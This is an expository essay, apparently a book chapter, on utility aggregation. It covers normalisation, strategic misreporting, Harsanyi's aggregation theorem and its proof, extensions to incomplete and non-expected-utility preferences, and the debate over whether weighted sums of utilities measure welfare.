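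Their policy example also shows that a worst-to-best scale can rank policies differently from a money scale. A monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, or charges everyone $30 if the law forbids different prices. With different prices, the consumer surplus is $10,000 for students and $61,250 for adults. With a single price, it is $2,500 for students and $80,000 for adults, so the total in dollars is higher. On a scale where 0 is no surplus and 1 is the surplus at a price of zero, moving to the single price lowers the students from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults from 0.25 to 0.33. If the two groups are the same size, the total on this scale is higher with different prices, but it is higher with the single price if students make up less than about 29% of the buyers.

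### An option nobody chooses

When there are only two options, scaling each member's utilities from 0 to 1 makes every preference count as one point, so adding utilities is the same as majority voting. If one member prefers x and two prefer y, y wins by 2 to 1. Now suppose there is a third option, z, which the two members who prefer y like least. Those two each score y at 1, x at 0.8 and z at 0, while the first member scores x at 1, z at 0.5 and y at 0. The totals are now 2.6 for x and 2 for y, so x wins.

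| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second member | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Third member | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Now x wins by 2.6 to 2.0, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y, and the group still doesn't choose z. The second and third members dislike z so much that the gap between x and y takes up only a fifth of each of their scales, while it still takes up the whole of the first member's scale. Theorem 1 allows this because z is worse than both other options for two of the members, so z isn't comparable.

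Sen has a well-known example in which a menu rightly affects a choice. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take an apple if there were two. Peitler and Schlag use it to argue that menu independence is too strict. I don't think it helps here. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes for the guest, just as staying at home was two different outcomes for Maurice. But none of the three members thinks x is better because z is on the list.

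Normalising on each menu separately can also give the group cyclic preferences. For the three travellers, normalising on each pair of cities gives the same result as a majority vote, so their cycle returns and the travel agent can take their money as before. The paper on statistical normalization proves that every method of this kind, including equal variance, leads to cycles if it sets the scale separately for each menu.

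We can prevent the cycles by fixing the scale once, over all possible options. If z is one of these, x beats y even when z is unavailable. But the group then has to agree on which options are possible, and that can decide the result. If the three members stop regarding z as possible, y wins again. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may adjust the context to suit each case can justify almost any choice.

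### Misreporting

A fixed scale stops members from gaining influence by multiplying all their numbers, but they can still lie about the options between their best and worst. Suppose all three options are available and the second member falsely says that x is as bad as z. The total for x falls from 2.6 to 1.8, and y, that member's favourite, wins with 2.0. The group can't detect the lie from the numbers, because a member who really did find x as bad as z would report the same ones.

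Equal variance has the same weakness, because a member can pretend to care only about the choices that look close. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no method of putting utilities on a common scale that satisfies a Pareto condition and has no dictator is immune to lying. Critics raised the same problem with the Borda count, and Borda is said to have replied that he had designed it for honest people. Two medieval advocates of the same method recommended that voters first swear an oath to tell the truth.

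Lying doesn't always ruin the result. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studied people who divide several goods by relative utilitarianism and may report any utility function of a standard shape. They can reach an equilibrium, where each person's report is the best response to the others' reports, that divides the goods in a way close to what would happen if they all had equal incomes and bought what they truly wanted at market prices. Under some conditions, every equilibrium in which people don't randomise their reports has this property. This is reassuring about dividing goods, but it doesn't cover the three members, because they are choosing among x, y and z rather than dividing goods.

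### Power or welfare?

*VNM expected utility theory* interprets these sums as a way for members to share decision-making power rather than welfare. It proposes that each member state a utility for every outcome and that the group maximise the total. Each member's numbers would have a fixed mean and variance over time, so that nobody can dominate "by shouting giant numbers all the time". The post's two examples are deciding how much holiday each member gets and which charity to support. The method works the same way for both, although the choice of charity need not affect any member's welfare.

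The negative half of this claim is well supported. A scale from 0 to 1 can give the same numbers to someone with a great deal at stake and someone with very little, as with the two people whose choices of holiday matched. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, do treat the numbers as gains and losses in well-being, but they acknowledge that this is a moral judgement. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. This doesn't settle whether a weighted sum could measure welfare on some other basis.

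The claim about power is harder to assess, so let us test it on a committee of three that makes ten yes-or-no decisions. Two members always agree, and each cares equally about all ten. The third, Carol, always disagrees with them. If she also cares equally about all ten, she loses every time by 2 to 1. Her numbers have the same variance as theirs, but the committee would have made the same decisions without her. Now suppose she cares about only one of the ten. Giving her numbers the same variance means multiplying her stake in that decision by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. She then wins it by 3.2 to 2, whereas under majority voting she would have lost it.

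Equal variance can give a minority power over what it cares about most, which is an advantage over voting, but it doesn't guarantee anyone an equal influence on the results. "Equal" is also ambiguous, since in the resort example Ann and Bob tied on one scale and Ann won on another.

The post concedes that its method doesn't provide the same fairness in a single decision. It discusses Stuart Armstrong's example of a choice between two projects. One gives one unit of utility to everyone on Earth, and the other gives slightly over twelve billion units to one person, chosen at random, and takes one unit from everyone else. With about six billion people, the totals are nearly the same, and if there were trillions of such projects, it wouldn't matter which kind we chose. If there is only one, many people would object to the second kind. The post calls it an unfair distribution of power and suggests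 that you could give it a low utility in your own utility function. This gives a member a reason to vote against the project, but it means that the total of the normalised utilities isn't enough to determine what the group should do.

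## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove about a group?

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that a group already has a ranking of lotteries, instead of trying to construct the group's preferences from its members', as is done with Arrow's rules and the common scales. He proved that if this ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

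### The statement

The theorem is about a group of n members who all face the same lotteries and accept the same probabilities. It breaks down when members disagree about how likely things are. Its premises are:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, so the members have VNM utility functions u₁ to uₙ.
- The group's ranking satisfies the VNM axioms too, so it has a VNM utility function U.
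- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is Pareto indifference.

If we write u(P) for the expected utility of a lottery P, the conclusion is that there are weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant k such that, for every P,

U(P) = w₁u₁(P) + … + wₙuₙ(P) + k.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain that Harsanyi wanted the group's ranking to depend only on how things go for individuals, not on "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". A town that insists on preserving a ruined abbey violates Pareto indifference if every inhabitant is indifferent about it.

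Pareto indifference allows weights of either sign. Harsanyi suggested a stronger condition in a footnote, and later writers worked out what each condition implies. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato condenses the results that the economist John Weymark set out in 1991.

| Condition | What it requires of the group | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | It is indifferent between P and Q if every member is. | Any sign |
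| Semistrong Pareto | It ranks P at least as high as Q if every member does. | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and it prefers P if some member also does. | Positive |

The traveller and her friend show why the sign of the weights matters. Her utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 3/4 and 1, and his were 1, 1/2 and 0. Suppose the group's utilities are 1, 0 and 1. These equal 5 − 4u₁ − 4u₂, so both weights are negative. The group satisfies Pareto indifference, because no two different lotteries over the three cities leave both friends indifferent. But both friends prefer Bangkok to a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam, while the group prefers the lottery.

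The more familiar Pareto condition, under which the group prefers P to Q if every member does, can fail to apply. Suppose one of two members loves Amsterdam, the other hates it, and both are indifferent between Bangkok and Cardiff. They never both prefer the same lottery, so the group could prefer Cardiff to Bangkok without violating the condition, even though no weighted sum of their utilities gives that preference.

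Weak Pareto says that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does. This is enough to give weights that are zero or positive, but not all zero, if there is some lottery G that everyone prefers to another lottery H. Suppose every member ranks P at least as high as Q. If we mix a small share of G into P and the same share of H into Q, every member strictly prefers the first mixture, so the group does too. This holds however small the share is, so by continuity the group ranks P at least as high as Q. That is semistrong Pareto, so we can choose weights that are zero or positive. They can't all be zero, because the group prefers G to H.

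### Where the addition comes from

The theorem's premises don't mention adding utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the addition comes from with an example in which Ann and Bob each receive a piece of fruit and care only about their own. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. The group's utility is set at 1 when both receive bananas and 0 when both receive coconuts.

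Compare two coin tosses:

- Together: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
- Separately: on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

In both tosses Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the tosses, and by Pareto indifference so is the group. Its expected utilities must be equal, and since two coconuts are worth 0,

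U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry).

The value of giving both people something is now the value of giving Ann hers alone plus the value of giving Bob his alone. When Bob gets a coconut regardless, only Ann's preferences matter. She is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, so U(apple, coconut) is 0.6 × U(banana, coconut). If U(banana, coconut) is 0.7, then U(coconut, banana) is 0.3, because the two must add up to U(banana, banana), which is 1. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.57. The weights here are 0.7 and 0.3, but the premises also allow others, such as 0.2 and 0.8.

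### The proof

The general proof doesn't require outcomes that we can hand out to one person at a time.

We can describe each lottery P by its list of expected utilities, V(P) = (u₁(P), …, uₙ(P)). For the traveller and her friend, Bangkok has the list (3/4, 1/2), and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff has the list (1/2, 1/2).

*The group's utility depends only on the list.* If P and Q have the same list, every member is indifferent between them. The group is then also indifferent, by Pareto indifference, and U(P) = U(Q). So we can write U(P) = F(V(P)) for some function F.

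*F preserves mixtures.* If we mix P and Q in the proportions p and 1 − p, each member's expected utility for the result is p times that of P plus 1 − p times that of Q. The same is true of the group's expected utility, because the group satisfies the VNM axioms. So for any two lists v and v′ that come from lotteries,

F(pv + (1 − p)v′) = pF(v) + (1 − p)F(v′).

*A function that preserves mixtures is a weighted sum plus a constant.* Choose one list v₀, then as many others, v₁ to vₘ, as we can find whose differences from v₀ point in independent directions. Because the directions are independent, we can pick weights and a constant so that the weighted sum agrees with F on all these lists. Every other list v equals c₀v₀ + … + cₘvₘ, for some numbers c that add up to 1. If none of these numbers is negative, v is a mixture of the chosen lists, and the previous step shows that F agrees with the weighted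 sum there too. If some are negative, we move those terms to the other side and rescale, so that both sides become mixtures. For instance, v = 2v₁ − v₀ becomes

½v + ½v₀ = v₁.

Applying F to both sides gives F(v) = 2F(v₁) − F(v₀), and the weighted sum satisfies the same equation. So F is a weighted sum plus a constant on every list, which proves the theorem.

*The signs, and when the weights are unique.* Suppose there are two lotteries P and Q such that member i prefers P and everyone else is indifferent. The other members' terms cancel, leaving

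U(P) − U(Q) = wᵢ[uᵢ(P) − uᵢ(Q)].

Under semistrong Pareto the left side can't be negative, so neither can wᵢ. Under strong Pareto both are positive. The equation also determines wᵢ, so if there is such a pair for every member, a condition Pivato calls independent prospects, the weights are unique once we have fixed everyone's scale.

The weights are not unique if two members have the same utility function. Then u₁ + u₂, 2u₁ and 3u₁ − u₂ are all the same function, and only the total of the two weights matters. Semistrong Pareto still guarantees that some choice of weights has no negatives, by Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities.

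### What the theorem excludes

Suppose a group wants to protect whoever does worst, so it scores each outcome by the lowest utility any member gets from it. If the group then ranks lotteries by their expected score, its preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.

| | First member | Second member | Group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome d | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
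| Coin toss between a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The toss always leaves one member with 0, so its expected score is 0 and the group prefers d. But both members prefer the toss, because each expects 0.5 from it and only 0.3 from d. A weighted sum gives the toss 0.5(w₁ + w₂) and d 0.3(w₁ + w₂), so it ranks the toss higher, as both members do, whenever the weights are positive.

Less extreme rules fail in the same way. If the group adds the square roots of the members' utilities, a and b each score 1 and d scores about 1.1, so the group still prefers d to the toss.

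The group never overrules its members when the choice is between sure outcomes. The first member prefers a to d and the second prefers d to a, so there is no unanimous preference to respect. The conflict arises only because the Pareto condition is ex ante, meaning that it also applies to lotteries whose outcomes are not yet known. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the condition for sure outcomes and reject it for prospects. These philosophers could defend the group by pointing out that the members agree on the toss only because neither knows who will lose. A group can reasonably care about that, but acting on it means denying both members a gamble that each of them wants.

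The group could instead calculate each member's expected utility first and then take the lowest. The toss would score 0.5 and rank above d, as the members want. But it would also rank above both a and b, which violates independence. Whether a group has to satisfy that axiom is a separate question.

### What the group must already have

Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions behind the theorem "almost trivial", since they are only the Pareto principle and the VNM axioms. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, accept that both are standard in economics but think Harsanyi used them in a controversial way. Their statement of the theorem lists the group's VNM preferences as a separate premise, and it is a demanding one. The theorem tells us what form a group utility function must take if there is one. It doesn't apply to the three travellers who voted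 in circles or to the unanimity ordering with its gaps, because both satisfy Pareto indifference but neither has a utility function.

The premises also don't determine the weights. If the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of the weighted sum, its ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and strong Pareto for any positive weights. The traveller and her friend could therefore still go to either Bangkok or Cardiff, depending on their weights.

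If we double Bob's utilities, we have to halve his weight to keep the group's ranking the same. Mongin and Pivato credit Harsanyi with recognizing in 1955 that each observer would use their own utility functions and therefore their own weights for individuals. He later proposed choosing the members' scales so that all the weights are equal, which is always possible. If the traveller has three times the weight of anyone else, we can multiply her utilities by 3 and give everyone a weight of 1. This leaves her influence unchanged. Mongin and Pivato regret that Harsanyi gave up his earlier view. There is a separate dispute about whether such a weighted sum measures anyone's welfare.

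Arrow proved that no rule meeting his conditions works for all possible preferences, whereas Harsanyi proved a positive result about one given set of preferences. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover what the group would prefer if its members changed their minds, so Amartya Sen objected that the weights might change whenever the members' utilities did. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) answers this objection with a version for rules that assign a group ranking to every possible list of members' utility functions. It adds Arrow's independence condition, applied to utilities instead of rankings, and the weights are then the same for every list.

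Arrow's result does not apply to Mongin's rules because they start from utility functions rather than preferences, so doubling Bob's utilities may change what the group prefers. If we require that such rescaling leave the group's preferences unchanged, at most one member can have a nonzero weight, and with the usual Pareto condition that member is a dictator. To use Mongin's version without a dictator, we therefore need a reason to choose one scale for Bob over another.

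Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for an AI that would act on everyone's considered wishes. The online post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that such an AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities or risk making a choice that is worse for all of them. The argument assumes that the AI and all the people have VNM preferences. It doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't determine what the AI should do when people disagree.

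### When preferences have gaps

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) relaxes the premise that everyone's preferences are complete. It represents each member, and the group, by a set of utility functions, as Dubra and colleagues did for one agent. It proves that under semistrong Pareto, every function in the group's set is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions, one from each member's set, with no negative weights. The proof needs a technical condition, which we can meet if finitely many functions are enough to represent each member.

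The result is useful when each member has settled preferences but the group can't agree on exact weights. Suppose the traveller and her friend agree only that her utility should count between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as his. Every weight in that range puts Bangkok first, Cardiff second and Amsterdam last, so the group can rank all three cities, but it still can't rank every lottery. For example, take a lottery with an 80% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The group prefers this lottery to Cardiff if her weight is 1.2, but prefers Cardiff if it is 1.8. The unanimity ordering is the extreme case in which the group allows every pair of nonnegative weights.

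A group can also have complete preferences even when its members don't. It then has to choose both a utility function and a weight for each member, and the theorem determines neither.

With Pareto indifference alone, the group may use two utility functions from the same member's set, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative one. In an example from Danan and colleagues, the second member is undecided about outcome x.

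| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second member, one function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second member, another function | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The group's function equals the first member's function, plus twice the second member's first function, minus the second member's second function. It can't be written as a weighted sum of the first member's function and a single function for the second member. To match the group on y, z and w, both weights would have to be 1. The second member's utility for x would then have to be 3, but it is never above 1.

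Semistrong Pareto still allows a group to have a preference where all its members are undecided. If no member can compare an apple with an orange, the group may prefer the apple. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) proposes a condition called Pareto\* that prevents this. Under Pareto\*, if no member ranks P at least as high as Q, the group must not either. This also applies when some members prefer Q and the rest can't decide, since none of them ranks P at least as high as Q.

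Danan and colleagues showed that every function in the group's set must come from some combination of the members' functions. Kurata and Nakamura show that under Pareto\*, every combination of the members' functions must produce some function in the group's set, provided there are two outcomes that all the members' functions rank the same way. If all the members have the same set of functions, and the group satisfies both semistrong Pareto and Pareto\*, the group must have that set too.

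This makes a single group utility function harder to get, because a group with complete preferences violates Pareto\* if there is even one pair of lotteries that no member can compare. Pareto\* seems reasonable for a committee that is reporting its members' judgements, but a committee that has to choose between the apple and the orange may need to rank them even if no member can.

### Without expected utility

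McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, drop completeness, continuity and independence for both the members and the group, but they assume interpersonal comparisons from the start. A single ranking tells us whether one prospect is at least as good for Ann as another is for Bob. They then impose three conditions on the group:

- It is indifferent between two lotteries if each member faces the same prospect in both.
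- If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, it ranks lotteries as the individual ranking ranks the prospect that everyone faces.
- Swapping people's positions makes no difference, even if we swap them in only one part of a lottery.

These conditions imply that the group judges a lottery by the prospect of someone who has an equal chance of being each member. The proof is short for a group of two, Ann and Bob. By the third condition, any lottery is as good as one in which a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob swap positions. In this new lottery, each of them faces the average of their two original prospects. By the first condition, it is as good as a lottery in which a single draw from that average prospect determines the outcome for both. By the second condition, the group ranks such lotteries as the individual ranking ranks the prospect that Ann and Bob share.

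If the individual ranking follows expected utility, the group maximises the expected total. If it follows a theory like Buchak's, the group can care about equality. McCarthy and colleagues give an example with four people, using r(p) = p² and utilities equal to the numbers shown.

| Distribution | Value to someone equally likely to be each person |
|---|---|
| A: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| B: 5, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8125 |
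| C: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| D: 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3125 |

The group prefers A to B but D to C, which is Allais's pattern with people in place of tickets. Neither choice affects the last two people, but changing how well off they are reverses the group's ranking of what happens to the first two.

The group can also use the worst-off rule if each individual judges a prospect by its worst possible outcome. Such a person prefers a certain 0.3 to an even chance of 1 or 0. In the earlier example, both members would then prefer d to the toss, and the group would agree with them. So the example counts against the worst-off rule only when the members maximise expected utility.

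This freedom has a drawback, since McCarthy and colleagues show that, under their conditions, a strong enough Pareto condition is nearly equivalent to independence for the individual ranking. For instance, if Bob is certain to get 0 either way, the worst-off rule ranks giving Ann 0.3 and giving her 1 equally, although Ann prefers 1.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives expected utility for the group without assuming it. It uses two weak dominance conditions, one over the states that might occur and one over individuals. Together they imply that the group's evaluation is a sum over both states and people, even if the number of people varies. Someone who doubts that a group must satisfy the VNM axioms may find these conditions easier to accept.

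### When the group nearly respects unanimity

Real groups may sometimes overrule their members slightly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, keeps the VNM axioms but relaxes semistrong Pareto by an amount ε. If every member ranks P at least as high as Q, the group may still prefer Q, but its utility for Q can exceed its utility for P by at most ε. He proves that this condition holds if and only if some nonnegatively weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery. So if a group violates semistrong Pareto only slightly, its utility function is still close to such a sum.

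For a finite list of outcomes, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation. We can check this with the worst-off rule. Suppose two members can each end up with 1 or 0, so the group scores 1 if both get 1 and 0 otherwise. Both members are indifferent between a toss in which they win or lose together and a toss in which exactly one of them wins. The group gives the first toss 0.5 and the second 0, a violation of 0.5. The nearest weighted sum should then miss by 0.25, and ½u₁ + ½u₂ − ¼ does so on every outcome:

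| | Both get 1 | Only one gets 1 | Both get 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's score | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

An error of 0.25 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, so the worst-off rule is not even approximately a weighted sum. The bound is informative only when ε is small compared with the range of the group's utilities. Nascimento's result relaxes only the Pareto condition, so it doesn't cover a group that violates the VNM axioms, even one whose majority votes are only occasionally cyclic.

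## Is the weighted sum a measure of welfare?

Under utilitarianism, a group should maximise its members' total welfare. Harsanyi's theorem is about the total of their VNM utilities, which we infer from their choices among lotteries. Harsanyi treated the two totals as the same, and critics have disputed this since the 1970s.

### When welfare and VNM utility come apart

Suppose we can measure welfare in units that mean the same for everyone, and that Ann's and Bob's VNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare, which makes them both cautious. A coin toss between welfare levels of 100 and 0 has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so each finds it as good as a guaranteed welfare of 25, although its expected welfare is 50.

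Now the group has to choose between two outcomes.

| Ann's and Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Total VNM utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian picks the first. A group that satisfies Harsanyi's premises and gives these VNM utilities equal weight picks the second.

This group adds its members' VNM utilities, which here are the square roots of their welfare, so it never overrules a preference they all share, as the earlier group could by adding the square roots of VNM utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that such a group follows prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. They conclude more generally that Harsanyi's premises tie a group's attitude to inequality to its members' attitude to risk. Ann and Bob would each take a certain 36 over an even chance of 100 or 0,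 and for the same reason the group prefers 36 for both to 100 for one and 0 for the other. If Ann and Bob were neutral about risks to their welfare, their VNM utilities would rise in a straight line with welfare, and total VNM utility could rank outcomes the same way as total welfare.

### Sen's objection and Weymark's

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate two objections to Harsanyi. One, from Amartya Sen, is that VNM utilities describe choices under risk, and nobody is obliged to use them to measure how well a person's life goes. The classical utilitarians had an idea of welfare that didn't involve lotteries, and Harsanyi never connected VNM utilities to that idea. Sen concluded that the theorem gave "only linearity".

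If welfare is a definite quantity, Harsanyi's theorem may count against utilitarianism. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that if VNM utility is not linear in welfare, the theorem proves utilitarianism false. Ann and Bob's group would then be right to choose 36 for each, although a utilitarian would choose differently.

John Weymark's objection, from 1991, doesn't depend on any idea of welfare. The VNM axioms concern only how an agent ranks lotteries. We proved that the utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit, but only among functions whose expected value gives the ranking. If all we want is a higher number for a preferred lottery, we can take each lottery's expected utility and cube it. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, use this example. If V = U³ for each member,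 a group that ranked lotteries by

U(Ann) + U(Bob)

now ranks them by

∛V(Ann) + ∛V(Bob).

Nobody's preferences have changed, but the group's formula no longer looks like a sum of utilities. Weymark called the choice of the expectational form "arbitrary", so he thought the formula's shape had no significance.

Weymark's objection does not change the group's ranking. Ann and Bob's group prefers 36 for each however we write the formula. To answer Weymark, we need a reason to write preferences in one form rather than another. To answer Sen, we also need to show that the resulting numbers measure welfare.

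Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act as a utilitarian without using the name, and called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". But if Sen is right that welfare is separate from von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, Ann and Bob's group doesn't act as a utilitarian would.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and VNM utility is of this kind. Experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is when it happens, which is closer to what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word.

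Welfare and VNM utility can even rank outcomes differently. For Ann and Bob, they differed only in the size of the gaps between outcomes. But our traveller might choose Cardiff every year because she remembers one splendid evening there, although she is bored for most of each visit and would enjoy Bangkok more.

If welfare consists of pleasant experience, Sen has in principle the independent measure he needs, and we can investigate whether people's choices match it. But many economists think a person's life goes well when their preferences are satisfied, and for them experience is the wrong thing to measure. John Broome, in a chapter in a volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, criticises the philosopher R. M. Hare for treating the strength of a preference as a feeling. Broome prefers a salary of £120,000 to one of £119,950, and that to one of £119,900, but says he doesn't have time to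 experience these preferences. He thinks Hare sometimes confuses the strength of a preference with the difference between the experiences that would follow, and so gives up the preference view for hedonism, the view that only pleasure counts.

### A utilitarian who faces lotteries

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by starting from the separate idea of welfare he asked for. They imagine an observer who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, as Bentham would have. They assume that each person's welfare and VNM utility rank sure outcomes in the same order, but not that differences in welfare match differences in utility. Their main assumption is that we can extend the observer's ranking to lotteries so that it satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

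It follows that the gaps do match. Suppose Ann's welfare falls from 10 to 9 and Bob's rises from 3 to 4. The total is unchanged, so the observer is indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's VNM utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, so Ann's weighted loss must equal Bob's weighted gain. The same is true if Ann's welfare falls from 9 to 8 while Bob's again rises from 3 to 4. Ann's two losses of utility are therefore equal, because each matches the same gain for Bob. Repeating this with smaller and smaller steps shows that each person's VNM utility rises in a straight line with their welfare. The full proof also requires continuity and enough variety among the outcomes for each person's welfare to vary separately.

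Welfare is now a VNM utility, so any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. The weights can still be unequal, because Harsanyi's premises don't determine them. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit this is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view, but they think measuring welfare was the decisive step.

The original example, in which Ann and Bob have square-root utilities, shows that the extension is a strong assumption. An observer who ranks outcomes by total welfare prefers 100 for one and 0 for the other to 25 for each, whoever gets the 100. By independence, the observer must also prefer a coin toss between the two unequal outcomes to 25 for each. But Ann and Bob are both indifferent between that toss and a certain 25, so the observer violates Pareto indifference, and no extension of this observer's ranking can satisfy all the conditions.

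Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi imposes the conditions on every social ranking, so he could hardly exempt the utilitarian one, and that Sen's objection did not question those conditions. This is a fair answer to a utilitarian who already accepts the conditions for lotteries. But someone else could accept them, notice that people are cautious about their welfare, and conclude that a group should not maximise total welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption rules this out. They reject a more direct axiom, which requires choices between coin tosses to match differences in welfare, because it assumes what is to be proved, but their own assumption excludes people like Ann and Bob just as completely.

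### Should everyone be neutral about risk?

We could also argue that the cautious Ann and Bob misjudge what is good for them. This argument requires what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. The hypothesis seems implausible at first, because it implies that a guaranteed welfare of 50 is no better for you than an even chance of 100 or 0.

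Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence that starts from impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Suppose Ann's VNM utility is the square root of her welfare, while Bob's is his welfare divided by 10. Both utilities rise from 0 to 10 as welfare rises from 0 to 100, so the group must give them equal weights to be impartial about who gets 100 and who gets 0. With those weights, giving Ann 36 and Bob 0 scores 6, but giving Bob 36 and Ann 0 scores 3.6, so no weights make the group impartial in both cases.

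So if a group satisfies Harsanyi's premises and is impartial about welfare, its members must all have the same attitude to risks to their welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk don't find this credible, but suggest that if there has to be a single attitude, neutrality stands out because it is symmetric. Symmetry is a rather weak reason to choose neutrality, since impartiality would be satisfied just as well if everyone were equally cautious. Anyone who thinks people may reasonably differ about risk can instead reject one of the premises.

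### Does welfare come in amounts?

We began by supposing that we can measure welfare in units. Greaves accepts that one life can be better than another for the person who lives it, and that people talk as if welfare came in amounts. For example, they say that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for someone well off. But she doubts that such talk determines a scale for welfare.

She compares welfare to the size of cubic packages. If my package is "twice as big" as yours, it needs a doorway twice as wide if that means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or twice the volume. The way we talk about size doesn't determine which of these is meant. Welfare may be similar. A level of 100 is four times a level of 25 on the scale we used for Ann and Bob, but if we take square roots, the levels become 10 and 5, and the first is only twice the second.

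If "welfare" had no exact meaning, Harsanyi can't have confused it with something else. He chose one of the meanings it could already have, much as physicists had to choose between two meanings of "mass" after the theory of relativity. With that meaning, his theorem establishes weighted utilitarianism if its premises are true. Greaves therefore thinks that Sen's question is about how to use the word "welfare". A utilitarian who measures Ann's and Bob's welfare by their VNM utilities and a prioritarian who measures it by the squares of those utilities can rank every lottery the same way. Greaves also thinks that Fleurbaey and Mongin's separate welfare numbers are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics".

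This argument is weaker if there are good reasons to think some other scale is the right one. Greaves knows of only three that don't rely on lotteries. We could count the steps between levels of happiness, where each step is the smallest difference a person can notice, as Edgeworth proposed. We could use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as the rate at which certain neurons fire. Or we could add up separate contributions from health, housing and other parts of life, but this fails if the value of one depends on another.

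Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list more, including two that health economists use. In a time trade-off, a state of health gets a value of ½ if two years in it are as good as one year in good health. This assumes that an extra year doesn't become less valuable as the years accumulate. In a person trade-off, the state gets ½ if putting two people in it is as good as putting one person in good health. That method already adds welfare across people, so it can't help justify doing so.

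Their most general method is to ask people to rank exchanges. If exchanging a bad holiday for a middling one is as good as exchanging the middling one for a good one, the middling holiday is halfway between the others. Someone who dislikes gambling, like one of the earlier tea drinkers, might answer clearly but choose among lotteries as if the halfway point were elsewhere. Sen's question would then be meaningful, because two measures of the same person's gains would disagree. Greaves's reply works only so far as people's answers are unclear, or we have no reason to treat them as measuring welfare.

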